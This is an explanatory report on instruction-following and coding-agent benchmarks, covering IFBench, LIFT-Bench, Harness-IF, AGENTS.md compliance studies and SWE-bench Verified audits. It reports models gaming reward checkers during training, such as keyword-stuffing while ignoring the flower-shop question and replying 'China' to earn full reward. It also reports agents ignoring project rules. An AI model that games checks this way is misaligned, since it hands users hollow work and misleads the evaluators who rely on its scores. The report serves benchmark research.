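Training on the checks made TÜLU-3-8B worse at answering ordinary requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares its replies with a reference model's, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. But its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 2.3 points.

The trained model had learned to prioritise constraints over the task. One training prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords such as "shoulder" and "interview", and at least six highlighted sections. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never worked out the price cut. When GPT-4.1 compared replies to IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed, it rated the replies from before training as better. Yoon and colleagues found the same trade-off in other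 small models, as described earlier.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a second model that rates the general quality of a reply. Replies that earned a reward from the checker gained an extra point if their quality rating was above a threshold and lost half a point if it wasn't. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but only 5.0 of the 11.1 points gained on IFEval remained, and 4.5 of the 19.1 gained on IFBench. This run was probably shorter, at 1,100 steps, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, much of the original gain on IFBench may have come from replies that met the constraint by neglecting the request.

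### The same pressure on IFBench

Developers can now train for IFBench, as they could for IFEval. Ai2's *IFBench* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, contains about 95,400 training prompts as well as the 300 test prompts. The code that checks the 58 test constraints is also public, so a developer could attach those constraints to millions of new requests and train on them without using any test prompts. Even a developer who used only the official training set would be training on constraints closely related to those in the test.

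The openness lets outsiders see what the benchmark measures and run it themselves, which Ai2 gives as one reason IFBench is useful to Artificial Analysis. But it also makes later scores harder to interpret. A score of 77% could come from general skill or from training on similar constraints, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Meta's report says that its team screened all the benchmarks for contamination, but a search for copied prompts would miss such training.

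Goldstein and colleagues measured how the official training data, IFTrain, affects a model. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and another on the training data for their own benchmark, LIFT-Bench, then tested both on five benchmarks. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench served as outside checks. People wrote the requirements for both, including requirements about what an answer should say.

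| Benchmark | Before training | Change after IFTrain | Change after LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Training on IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points, but there was no sign of improvement on the outside tests. The small drops on those tests could be due to chance, but a general gain in instruction following should have raised the scores.

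The median length of the replies also fell during training on IFTrain, from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model replied "China" and received the full reward. That constraint is one of IFBench's 58 types, so the same reply would pass there.

### Constraints on content and on parts of an answer

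LIFT-Bench changes what the grader checks and where each constraint applies. Each of its 784 tasks asks for a document on a given topic, and most supply an outline and attach constraints to individual sections. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and describe how the championships began. A program checks the first two requirements against that section alone, and a language model judges the third. On IFEval or IFBench, a requirement to write in German would apply to the whole reply.

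Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and all other constraints for 90%. A reply that ignores the topic is penalized but can still earn partial credit. Program-checked and judged constraints have equal weight within the 90%. If a task had the same number of each, a reply that followed the outline and met every program-checked constraint but no judged one would score 55%.

In training, though, the new reward removed the most obvious failure. Under IFTrain, 38% of replies eventually earned a high reward with fewer than 30 words, compared with none under LIFT-Train. Short replies are less likely when the prompt asks for a structured document, so Goldstein and colleagues also trained on tasks with no outline, written in IFEval's style. Replies didn't shrink to a few words there either. The topics still differed from IFTrain's, which leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement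 came from rewarding content.

The strongest models do very well when constraints apply to single sections. GPT-5.5 ranked first on those tasks with an average of 96%, but it averaged 71% and ranked fifth when every constraint applied to the whole document. Most models showed a similar drop, even when the total number of constraints was comparable. Kimi K3 led on the whole-document tasks with 84%. Rankings therefore depend on how much of the answer a constraint covers.

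The weak point is the judge, which accepted 45 of the 78 passages that human annotators had rejected. It rejected only 6 of the 227 they had accepted. At those rates, a model that actually met 70% of the judged constraints would appear to meet about 85%. The judge saw only the relevant section in this test, which helped. When it saw the whole document, it accepted 68 of the 78.

LIFT-Bench is also open to contamination by template. Its training data and the software that generates new tasks are public, and training on that data raised the model's LIFT-Bench score by 39.9 points but raised none of its other scores by more than 1.1 points.

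## Project rules: whether coding agents follow the instructions they are given

Most of the tests described so far give a model one prompt with a few constraints and check one reply. A coding agent gets its instructions from several sources. Its developer writes a system prompt, which holds standing instructions that come before any request. Each tool has a description of how to use it. The project may add a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that states the project's rules, and many agents load this file at the start of every session. The user then types a request, and often several more. The agent has to follow all these instructions over dozens of steps, and some apply only at certain moments, such as just before a commit. A high score on IFEval is therefore little evidence that an agent will keep following a rule, such as running the tests after each edit, throughout a long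 session.

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found a context file (AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md) in 26.3% of them. The median project's instructions were 818 words long, and 98.2% of the projects with such files stated at least one rule. About half had a rule on verifying work before declaring it done. A patch can pass every hidden test and still break these rules, which is one reason maintainers reject agents' code.

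### Longer instructions and longer sessions

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) pairs the system prompts of 50 real agent applications with user requests. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, compared with about 1.5 constraints in IFEval. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval but met 58.5% of the constraints in AGENTIF, and no model met every constraint in more than 27.2% of the instructions. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

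Constraints that apply only under some condition were especially hard. GPT-4o met 35.1% of them, compared with 58.0% of those stated plainly. Qi and colleagues retested four models on the conditional constraints they had failed, with the conditions removed. The models now complied in more than 30% of the cases, which suggests that the original errors in those cases were in detecting whether the condition applied.

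AgentIF still grades a single response, while *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) records everything an agent does in a session. It has 217 coding tasks for three scaffolds, with 7,098 yes-or-no checks, or about 33 per task. Eight models passed between 79.8% and 85.6% of the checks, but they passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of the tasks. As with reliable@10, much of that drop occurs because a single failure is enough to fail the whole task. The failed checks are also concentrated in some tasks. If errors were independent, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, would have passed every check in less than 1% of tasks instead of 28.1%.

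Most of the models did worse in longer sessions, although Claude Opus 4.5 did not. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), another test of coding agents over several turns, also reports that performance falls rapidly as the interaction gets longer. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a developers' report, describes an agent whose system prompt tells it to run tests after every edit. The agent does so for the first few turns and then stops, even though the instruction is still in its context. According to the report, such lapses occur mainly in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. Long sessions also tend to involve harder tasks, so these observations can't separate the effect of forgetting from that of task difficulty.

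### Obedience or habit

An agent may pass a check because it followed the rule or because it would have done the same thing anyway. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Harness-IF*. They wrote a library of 642 rules, drawing at first on the instruction files of public software projects, and built 60 coding tasks in which the user makes several requests. Each task places 25 to 35 rules in the system prompt, tool descriptions, project files, user messages, and descriptions of "skills" (reusable instructions for a type of job). Twelve models attempted every task three times, producing 2,160 runs and 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 different rules.

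One rule forbids the agent to create an extra documentation file. Two agents created one anyway, because the task lent itself to an explanation. Huang and colleagues ran tasks without the rule on nine model builds to find out what agents do by default. A rule counts as against-prior, or opposed to the default, if at least five of the nine builds break it when it isn't stated, and as aligned with the default if at least five follow it.

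Here are invented results for that rule and an aligned one, with ten runs of one agent in each cell:

| Rule | Label | Passes when the rule is absent | Passes when the rule is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not add a documentation file | Against-prior | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Keep the existing function names | Aligned | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Ordinary accuracy counts all the runs with the rule present, which gives 16 of 20, or 80%. Against-prior accuracy counts only the first row, which gives 6 of 10, or 60%. Ordinary accuracy is higher because it includes ten passes from the aligned rule, and the agent would probably have got nine of those without reading the rule.

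Against-prior accuracy removes much, but not all, of the credit for habit. In the example, two of the six passes would probably have happened without the rule, so the rule changed the outcome in about four of the ten runs, but the measure counts all six. The against-prior label also comes from a majority of builds, so a rule can oppose the habits of most models and still match those of the model under test.

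All 12 models scored lower on the against-prior rules. The table shows the top model and the three pairs of neighbours that trade places.

| Model | Accuracy | Against-prior accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
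| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

Across the whole group, overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% and against-prior accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%. The gap between the two ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 points and averaged 5.8. It understates the difference between against-prior rules and the rest, because overall accuracy includes the against-prior rules, which make up 52% of the verdicts. Agents scored about 12 points lower on average on against-prior rules than on all the other rules.

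The gap between aligned and against-prior rules is unsurprising. Before a rule is stated, agents already comply with aligned rules at a high rate and with against-prior rules at a low one, so stating the rules would have to raise compliance far more for the against-prior group to close the gap. Some against-prior rules, such as a strict limit on file size, may also be harder to satisfy. The gap therefore shows that ordinary accuracy counts habitual behaviour as instruction following, but it doesn't measure how readily an agent changes its behaviour when given a rule.

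### How far to trust the Harness-IF scores

The grader is the largest source of doubt. GPT-5.2 was used for 86.8% of the verdicts, either as the sole judge or after an initial check by a program. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade a sample, it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts. The kappa was only 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier version of the judge had agreed with human reviewers 69.0% of the time. Accuracy measured at 80% with GPT-5.2 as the judge could therefore be quite different with another judge.

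The direction of the gap doesn't depend on the judge. In the 5,013 verdicts that programs decided without the judge, all 12 models again did worse on against-prior rules, by an average of 13.1 points. This gap is larger partly because programs check a different mix of rules.

The labels are less reliable than the nine-build procedure suggests, because that procedure supplied only 44.1% of the labels for against-prior verdicts. Another 46.5% came from earlier curation, and the origin of the remaining 9.4% is unknown. Five of the nine builds were also among the 12 models tested. This overlap seems to matter little, since the average gap was 6.1 points for those five models and 5.6 for the other seven.

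Huang and colleagues also chose the 60 tasks from 80 candidates partly by how well they separated the models, which may exaggerate the differences between them. Even so, the differences between models next to each other in the ranking are too small to be reliable. When the comparison includes only rules that every model had a clear chance to follow, the 95% interval for the difference between each such pair includes zero. A model's accuracy on a single task varied by an average of 15.6 points over three attempts, more than the 13.7 points between the first and last models overall. The three swaps in rank in the table could easily be due to chance.

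A separate pilot tested what happens when two instructions contradict each other. Nine older builds followed system prompts, project files and user messages about equally often, and followed all three more often than tool and skill descriptions. In OctoBench, however, every model followed the user's request over the project file in at least two-thirds of cases, and the system prompt usually took priority over the project file too. The pilot used only four pairs of style rules and OctoBench's conflict test used only 32 tasks, so the results may differ because of the particular conflicts chosen.

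### A rule that no agent follows by accident

A simpler way to rule out habit is to require something that no agent does unprompted. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so whenever it appeared with the rule, the instruction was the cause. The rule is also so easy to follow that failures can't come from a lack of skill.

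McMillan ran 1,650 sessions and varied the context file. Its length (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule, the number of files and a contradictory instruction had no detectable effect on compliance. The evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and number of files. The task mattered more, and compliance differed by 26.2 points between two of the tasks. Compliance also fell during a session. The odds of compliance dropped by about 5.6% on average with each additional function, although much of the drop came in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not predicted it, but it also appeared in a second codebase.

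In November 2026, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, used a similar marker to test the effect of wording. They added one rule to the end of real context files in 86 tasks from 10 repositories, and wrote it in four ways:

- **Direct order:** add the comment to every Python function you add or modify.
- **Order with a reason:** the same, because an audit system uses the comment.
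- **Condition:** if you add or modify a Python function, add the comment.
- **Prohibition:** never add or modify a Python function without the comment.

All four require the same behaviour, and the same program checked compliance with each. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent touched had the comment.

| Model (scaffold) | Direct order | With a reason | Condition | Prohibition |
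|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (qwen-code) | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (qwen-code) | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

In the three combinations where wording made a detectable difference, agents followed an instruction less often when it was worded as a condition than when it was a direct order, with or without a reason. This fits the AgentIF result, since the agent must first notice that the condition applies. The best wording varied, however. Giving a reason made Claude Sonnet 5 follow the instruction less often and gpt-oss-120b more often. Each style was tested with only one sentence, so the differences could come from some detail of the sentence rather than the style.

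As on OctoBench, all-or-nothing scoring lowers the figures. But the two open models scored near zero because they rarely followed the rule in any wording. Tsuchida and colleagues ran those models only with qwen-code, so the cause may be the models, the scaffold or the combination.

Better wording may not help when a rule conflicts with the task. Tsuchida and colleagues cite *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), in which four models never obeyed project rules that required them to refuse to contribute. Putting the exact text of the rule in the prompt made no difference.

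### Rules in real projects

Experiments with planted rules don't show whether agents follow the rules that projects write for themselves. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. The commits came from 268 public repositories and three agents: GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

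A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Voria and colleagues kept the 6,552 that the model classed as explicit, actionable and having effects visible in the resulting files. This excluded instructions to run the linter, a program that checks code style, because following them may leave no trace.

For each instruction, a second model then wrote ten scripts to check compliance and ten test cases, each pairing an invented commit that obeys the instruction with one that breaks it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it handled at least two test cases correctly and another script agreed with it on at least 60% of those. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions. Only 2,053 of these instructions had any commit that touched a relevant type of file, so the results cover 13.8% of the original candidate instructions.

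On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

Part of this split arises because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so their compliance rates had to be 0% or 100%. But 86.2% of the 819 instructions with at least five commits also had rates of 0% or 100%. If each commit had an independent 60% chance of complying, at most 9% of these instructions would be expected to have such rates.

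The scripts are another possible cause. When one author checked 94 accepted scripts by hand, only 67 (71.3%) correctly tested their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file as a requirement. A script that requires the example's file name may fail every commit, so the instruction appears never to be followed. Scripts can also overstate compliance. Given a commit with no relevant files, 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported compliance. Voria and colleagues filtered out such commits by file type, but a commit can touch the right type of file and still have nothing to do with the rule. Scripts also read whole files rather than the changed lines, so an old violation can count against an agent each time it edits that file. These errors repeat from commit to commit, so they push an instruction's measured compliance towards 0% or 100%. Some of the split is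 probably real, but nobody knows how much.

On average, Copilot followed its instructions more often (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%). Its lead over Claude Code held among instructions with more commits, but the agents were given different rules, so Copilot may have had easier ones. Agents followed rules about the details of code (63.6%) more often than rules about testing (49.2%).

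### Why the laboratory and field figures can't be subtracted

Harness-IF's lowest accuracy (72.1%) and the field average (59.8%) measure different quantities, so the 12-point gap between them doesn't show that agents are less accurate in the field.

Harness-IF counts every verdict equally, while Voria and colleagues compute a compliance rate for each instruction and then average the rates. Suppose one rule applies to 100 commits and agents follow it in 90, while another applies to a single commit and agents don't follow it. The first method gives 90 of 101, or 89%, and the second gives 45%, the average of 90% and 0%.

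The two studies also test different rules. Harness-IF can check from its logs whether an agent ran a command, but the field study had to drop most rules of that kind. About half of Harness-IF's verdicts concern against-prior rules, and the share in the field is unknown. One study uses a judge that another model often disagrees with, and the other uses scripts that are wrong about 30% of the time. The field data identify the agent product but not the model behind it, and a developer may have told the agent to ignore a rule for a particular commit.

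Voria and colleagues did not observe what the agents would have done without each instruction, so the 59.8% compliance rate may include cases where the agents would have done the same thing without the context file. To measure the effect of a real rule, researchers would need to run the same tasks in the same repository with and without the rule, and apply the same checker to both sets of commits.

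## SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench grades an agent's patch with the project's own tests. Developers wrote those tests to accompany their own fixes and had no reason to expect anyone to judge other solutions with them. Some of them reject patches that fix the reported problem. An automatic filter in 2023 and a large human review in 2024 removed many of these tests but missed others.

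### From pull requests to tasks

Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark from pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and, if they approve, merge into the code. The construction had five steps:

1. **Collect.** Starting from a list of the most downloaded Python packages, they gathered 93,139 pull requests from 12 projects. They chose popular projects because these tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors.
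2. **Filter by content.** They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed a test file.
3. **Split.** A script sorted each pull request's changes by file path. Changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the rest became the gold patch. The title and text of the linked issue became the task description.
4. **Run.** They ran the tests on the old code, applied the gold patch and ran them again. They dropped a task if the code failed to install or if no test went from failing to passing.
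5. **Check for new names.** A test may call a function that the fix itself introduced, and an agent can't be expected to guess its name. They therefore dropped tasks whose tests, when run on the old code, produced the errors that Python gives for missing names.

| Project | Pull requests | After step 2 | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
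| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Nine others | 49,138 | 5,461 | 829 |
| Total | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

Django supplies 37% of the tasks in the full SWE-bench and, as Raykar (2025) notes on the blog of the software company nilenso, over 40% of those in SWE-bench Verified. The rest come from libraries, and no tasks come from web applications. A resolved rate therefore mainly measures how well an agent repairs mature, well-tested Python packages.

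The filters also limit the kinds of work the benchmark covers. A change qualifies only if someone described the problem in an issue, someone wrote a test that fails without the fix, and the maintainers merged the result. Work that tests seldom capture, such as making code easier to read, is therefore rarely included. Three-fifths of the tasks have exactly one fail-to-pass test, so a single test often decides whether the agent has resolved the issue.

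### The 2024 review

One of the original tasks shows why a review was needed. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored its `copy` option. The maintainers decided to retire the option, so the hidden test requires a deprecation warning, which tells users that a feature will be removed. The test also checks for the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent never sees. An agent would fail if it made the option work or worded the warning differently.

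To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer rated the description and the fail-to-pass tests from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe), estimated how long the fix would take, and noted any other major fault.

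For both the description and the tests, OpenAI kept the worst of the three developers' ratings. It discarded a task if either of these was 2 or higher, so one developer's objection was enough. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. At least 31% had both problems. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, which left about 539. It then kept as many of the longer tasks as possible and filled the remaining places at random to reach 500.

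OpenAI acknowledged that this rule would discard some sound tasks, and GPT-4o's scores support this. With the best scaffold tested, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. If the 500 tasks in Verified are typical of those that passed the review, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the discarded tasks, since 0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × 8% ≈ 16%. The discarded tasks were therefore much harder to pass, but not all were impossible.

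Scores might also have risen because the new set was easier, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores rose within these groups too, most clearly among the easier tasks, which suggests that removing unfair tasks accounts for at least part of the increase.

However, the review shifted the benchmark towards shorter tasks. The developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% (45 of 500) in SWE-bench Verified. One explanation is that longer changes have more details that a test can require and an issue can omit. Consistent with this explanation, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (October 2026), which reuses the developers' ratings, reports that gold patches average 78 lines for tasks with unfair tests and 14 lines for tasks with fair ones.

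### The 2026 audit

In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
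| Tests of unstated behaviour | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. The task is to make these diagrams show the types declared for variables. The gold patch does this partly through a new function, `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. A test file imports that function by name at the top, so if an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, Python can't load the file and every test in it fails, even if the diagrams are correct.

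The check for new names should have removed this task in 2023, because the old code has no `get_annotation`, so the import would have failed there too. It is unclear how the task got through.

In sympy-18199, the tests cover behaviour that the description leaves out. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The description reports only that the function misses the solution zero when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`.

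The original pull request fixed three issues in this function and also made it work when *p* is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the task description includes only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. This looks like another mistake in how the benchmark was built, since Jimenez and colleagues meant to combine the text of all the issues that a pull request resolves.

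### Why the first reviewers missed them

Three developers had approved each of these tasks in 2024. Using more reviewers helps to catch faults that are hard to see. If each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of noticing a fault, all three will miss it 22% of the time, while six would all miss it 5% of the time. The engineers in 2026 were also looking at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those tasks were more likely to have faults.

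*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives further evidence that the 2024 review missed faults. It rechecked 981 tasks from that review on which all three developers had agreed about whether the tests were fair, and removed 148. In most or all of these, the developers had approved a test that requires an exact error message missing from the description. The paper also removed tasks on which its authors couldn't agree, but they seldom disagreed.

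Some of those removals are debatable, because whether a test is too strict depends on what a competent engineer could infer. In one example, Django printed a raw error trace instead of a readable message when a user left out part of a command. The test checks for a specific line about an invalid number, but Python's standard argument parser produces that line by itself, so most correct fixes would probably print it.

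### How many tasks are faulty

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and faulty tests are one cause of such trouble. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

The true number of faulty tasks is probably higher. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, and a model can pass an overly strict test if it happens to choose the detail the test requires. If 5% of the unaudited tasks were faulty, the total would be about 100, or 20% of the benchmark. The audit was also poorly suited to finding low-coverage tests, which let wrong fixes pass.

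Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. Epoch AI based that estimate partly on the fact that maintainers had merged every fix and partly on the fact that three people had checked every task. The merges are weak evidence, because a merged fix shows only that one solution is acceptable, and the audit casts doubt on the checks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page.

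The faults matter most for comparisons between strong models. Of the 138 audited tasks, all of which were hard for o3, 82 were faulty and 56 were sound, so a stronger model could improve on more faulty tasks than sound ones. Before the audit, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks that could in principle have come entirely from the faulty ones.

### Scores above the ceiling

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit, 80.9%, was just below that. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

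Scores have since risen far above 84%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports 96.0%, or 480 tasks, averaged over five trials. Even if the model solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 faulty ones. Anthropic still says that human engineers verified all 500 tasks as solvable.

So 84% was never a strict limit. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and a test that rejects many correct solutions may still accept some. If the faulty tests rejected half of an agent's correct solutions, an agent that solved every task would score 91.8%. There are several ways in which a model could do better than that:

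- **Inference from the code.** The pylint test file imports `get_annotation` together with an existing function called `get_visibility`. A model that follows the project's naming habits might arrive at the right name. It is much less likely to reproduce a long error message word for word.
- **Doing more than the task asks.** An agent that reworked `nthroot_mod` thoroughly might also fix the two bugs that the description omits. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, at its higher effort settings, tends to change more than a task requires. This lowers its score on another coding benchmark, but it could help with tests of unstated behaviour.
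- **Memory.** The model may have seen the merged fix in training. OpenAI suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible.
- **Retrieval at test time.** The agent may find the fix in the project's later history. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes all history after the original issue and blocks network access.

The score alone can't show which of these happened. One way to test for memorization would be to rename `get_annotation` to something equally natural in the hidden tests and the gold patch. Over many such tasks, a model that infers names from the code should score about the same on average with either name, while one that has memorized the fix would score higher with the original.

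In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would list the audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume and any checks for leaked answers, and give a second score on a cleaner subset. For Claude Opus 5, a second score that excluded the 82 faulty tasks would be between 95.2% (if the model passed all 82) and 100% (if it passed only 62). Either way, the remaining tasks leave little room to separate the best models.

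### Tests written for one change

The developers had good reason to write the tests this way. A test in a software project mainly checks that a particular change works and that later work doesn't break it. The team maintains the tests and the code together, so a test can safely use an internal function name or check the exact text of a message. If someone renames the function, they update the test at the same time.

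A benchmark needs tests that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. A project's tests check for one solution, including choices its author could have made differently. They may also cover anything else the author changed in the same pull request. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that many gold patches go beyond the issue and improve the structure of the surrounding code. The agent sees only the issue, which a user may have written before anyone decided what the fix should do.

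Testers can reduce part of this problem through the prompt. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function and update the visible tests to match, which may be a sensible change, but the hidden tests will still call the old name. The instruction helps preserve existing names but doesn't help with new ones, such as `get_annotation`.

### Screening tasks automatically

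*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* cites a cost of about $100 and an hour of work for human review of each task, and newer datasets contain thousands of tasks. The study therefore examines how well language models can find faulty tasks, and presents a system called ExLabel.

ExLabel first uses a language model to rate tasks that people have already rated. For each task, the model compares its rating with the human one and stores a short lesson, such as a warning against tests that reject reasonable alternative fixes. To rate a new task, the system retrieves the three most relevant lessons and gives them to the model along with the task's description, gold patch and tests.

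The study compared ExLabel with five alternatives on Python tasks from the 2024 review. The alternatives were the same model without lessons, the same model given the three most similar rated tasks as examples (SimpleRAG), two general coding agents (Claude Code and Codex), and SPICE, an earlier screening tool with fixed criteria. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model, converted from percentages to numbers of tasks. The study calls the second judgement "test coverage", but the human ratings behind it mainly concern tests that reject valid solutions.

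| Method | Unclear descriptions found (of 18) | Clear descriptions wrongly flagged (of 282) | Unfair tests found (of 56) | Fair tests wrongly flagged (of 109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| SimpleRAG | 9 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| SPICE | 18 | 81 | 50 | 26 |
| ExLabel | 11 | 7 | 52 | 23 |

ExLabel found nearly all the unfair tests, but it also flagged about a fifth of the fair ones. With this model, SPICE did almost as well on tests. SPICE found every unclear description, but it flagged so many clear ones that over 80% of its warnings were false.

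The coding agents could explore the whole repository but still missed most of the unfair tests. One task is to deprecate a Django template feature, and its test requires the exact text of the warning. Both agents found other Django tests that check exact warnings and concluded that the wording was part of the intended behaviour. Those tests show that Django's developers check exact wording, but an agent can't use them to work out the wording required here. The human reviewers had judged the test unfair because the task description doesn't give the wording.

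These results probably overstate how well screening works on difficult cases. The evaluation included only tasks on which all the human reviewers agreed, and it excluded the inconsistent ratings about error messages. ExLabel with the same model also performed much worse in seven other programming languages, where it found only 9 of 26 unclear descriptions and wrongly flagged 32 clear ones.

Screening may still be useful for choosing training data, where losing some sound tasks does little harm. A small model trained on all of an agent's successful solutions to tasks from a set of 5,000 scored 54.4% on SWE-bench Verified. When it was trained only on the solutions that ExLabel's screening kept, which were fewer than half, it scored 66.2%. However, the same human ratings shaped both ExLabel and SWE-bench Verified, so the screening may be more likely to keep training tasks that resemble the benchmark.

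For a benchmark, wrongly flagged tasks are a bigger problem, because most tasks are sound. If ExLabel screened the tests of SWE-bench Verified with the error rates in the table, and all 82 faulty tasks had unfair tests, it would flag about 76 of them and about 88 of the other 418. More than half of its warnings would be false, so people would still have to check them, but they would read 164 tasks instead of 500. In practice it would probably find fewer of the 82, because three human reviewers had already missed these faults and ExLabel was trained on the same reviewers' ratings.

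## Strengthened tests: wrong fixes that pass SWE-bench

The tests in SWE-bench can also be too lenient and pass patches that handle the reported case but get others wrong. Researchers have counted these false passes by reading agents' patches, comparing their behaviour with the gold patch's, and writing stricter tests. Their estimates for SWE-bench Verified range from under 10% to about 20% of passing patches.

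### Solutions in the issue text

*SWE-Bench+*, a 2024 paper that grew into a York University thesis in July 2025, compared the passing patches of an early agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, against the fixes that developers had merged. In the 2024 version, the issue report or its comments gave away the solution for 32.67% of the patches, and 31.08% looked suspicious because the tests were weak. In the thesis, the figures are 33.47% and 24.70%. Both versions used the same agent and benchmark, so the classification probably depended partly on judgement.

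A leaked solution and a weak test are separate problems. In the Django username task, for example, the agent used the pattern Grosse had suggested, and its patch is correct. Users often suggest fixes in real bug reports, so such tasks are realistic, but they don't show whether an agent could have worked out the fix itself. A solution that appears only in the comments can't have helped, because SWE-bench doesn't show agents the comments.

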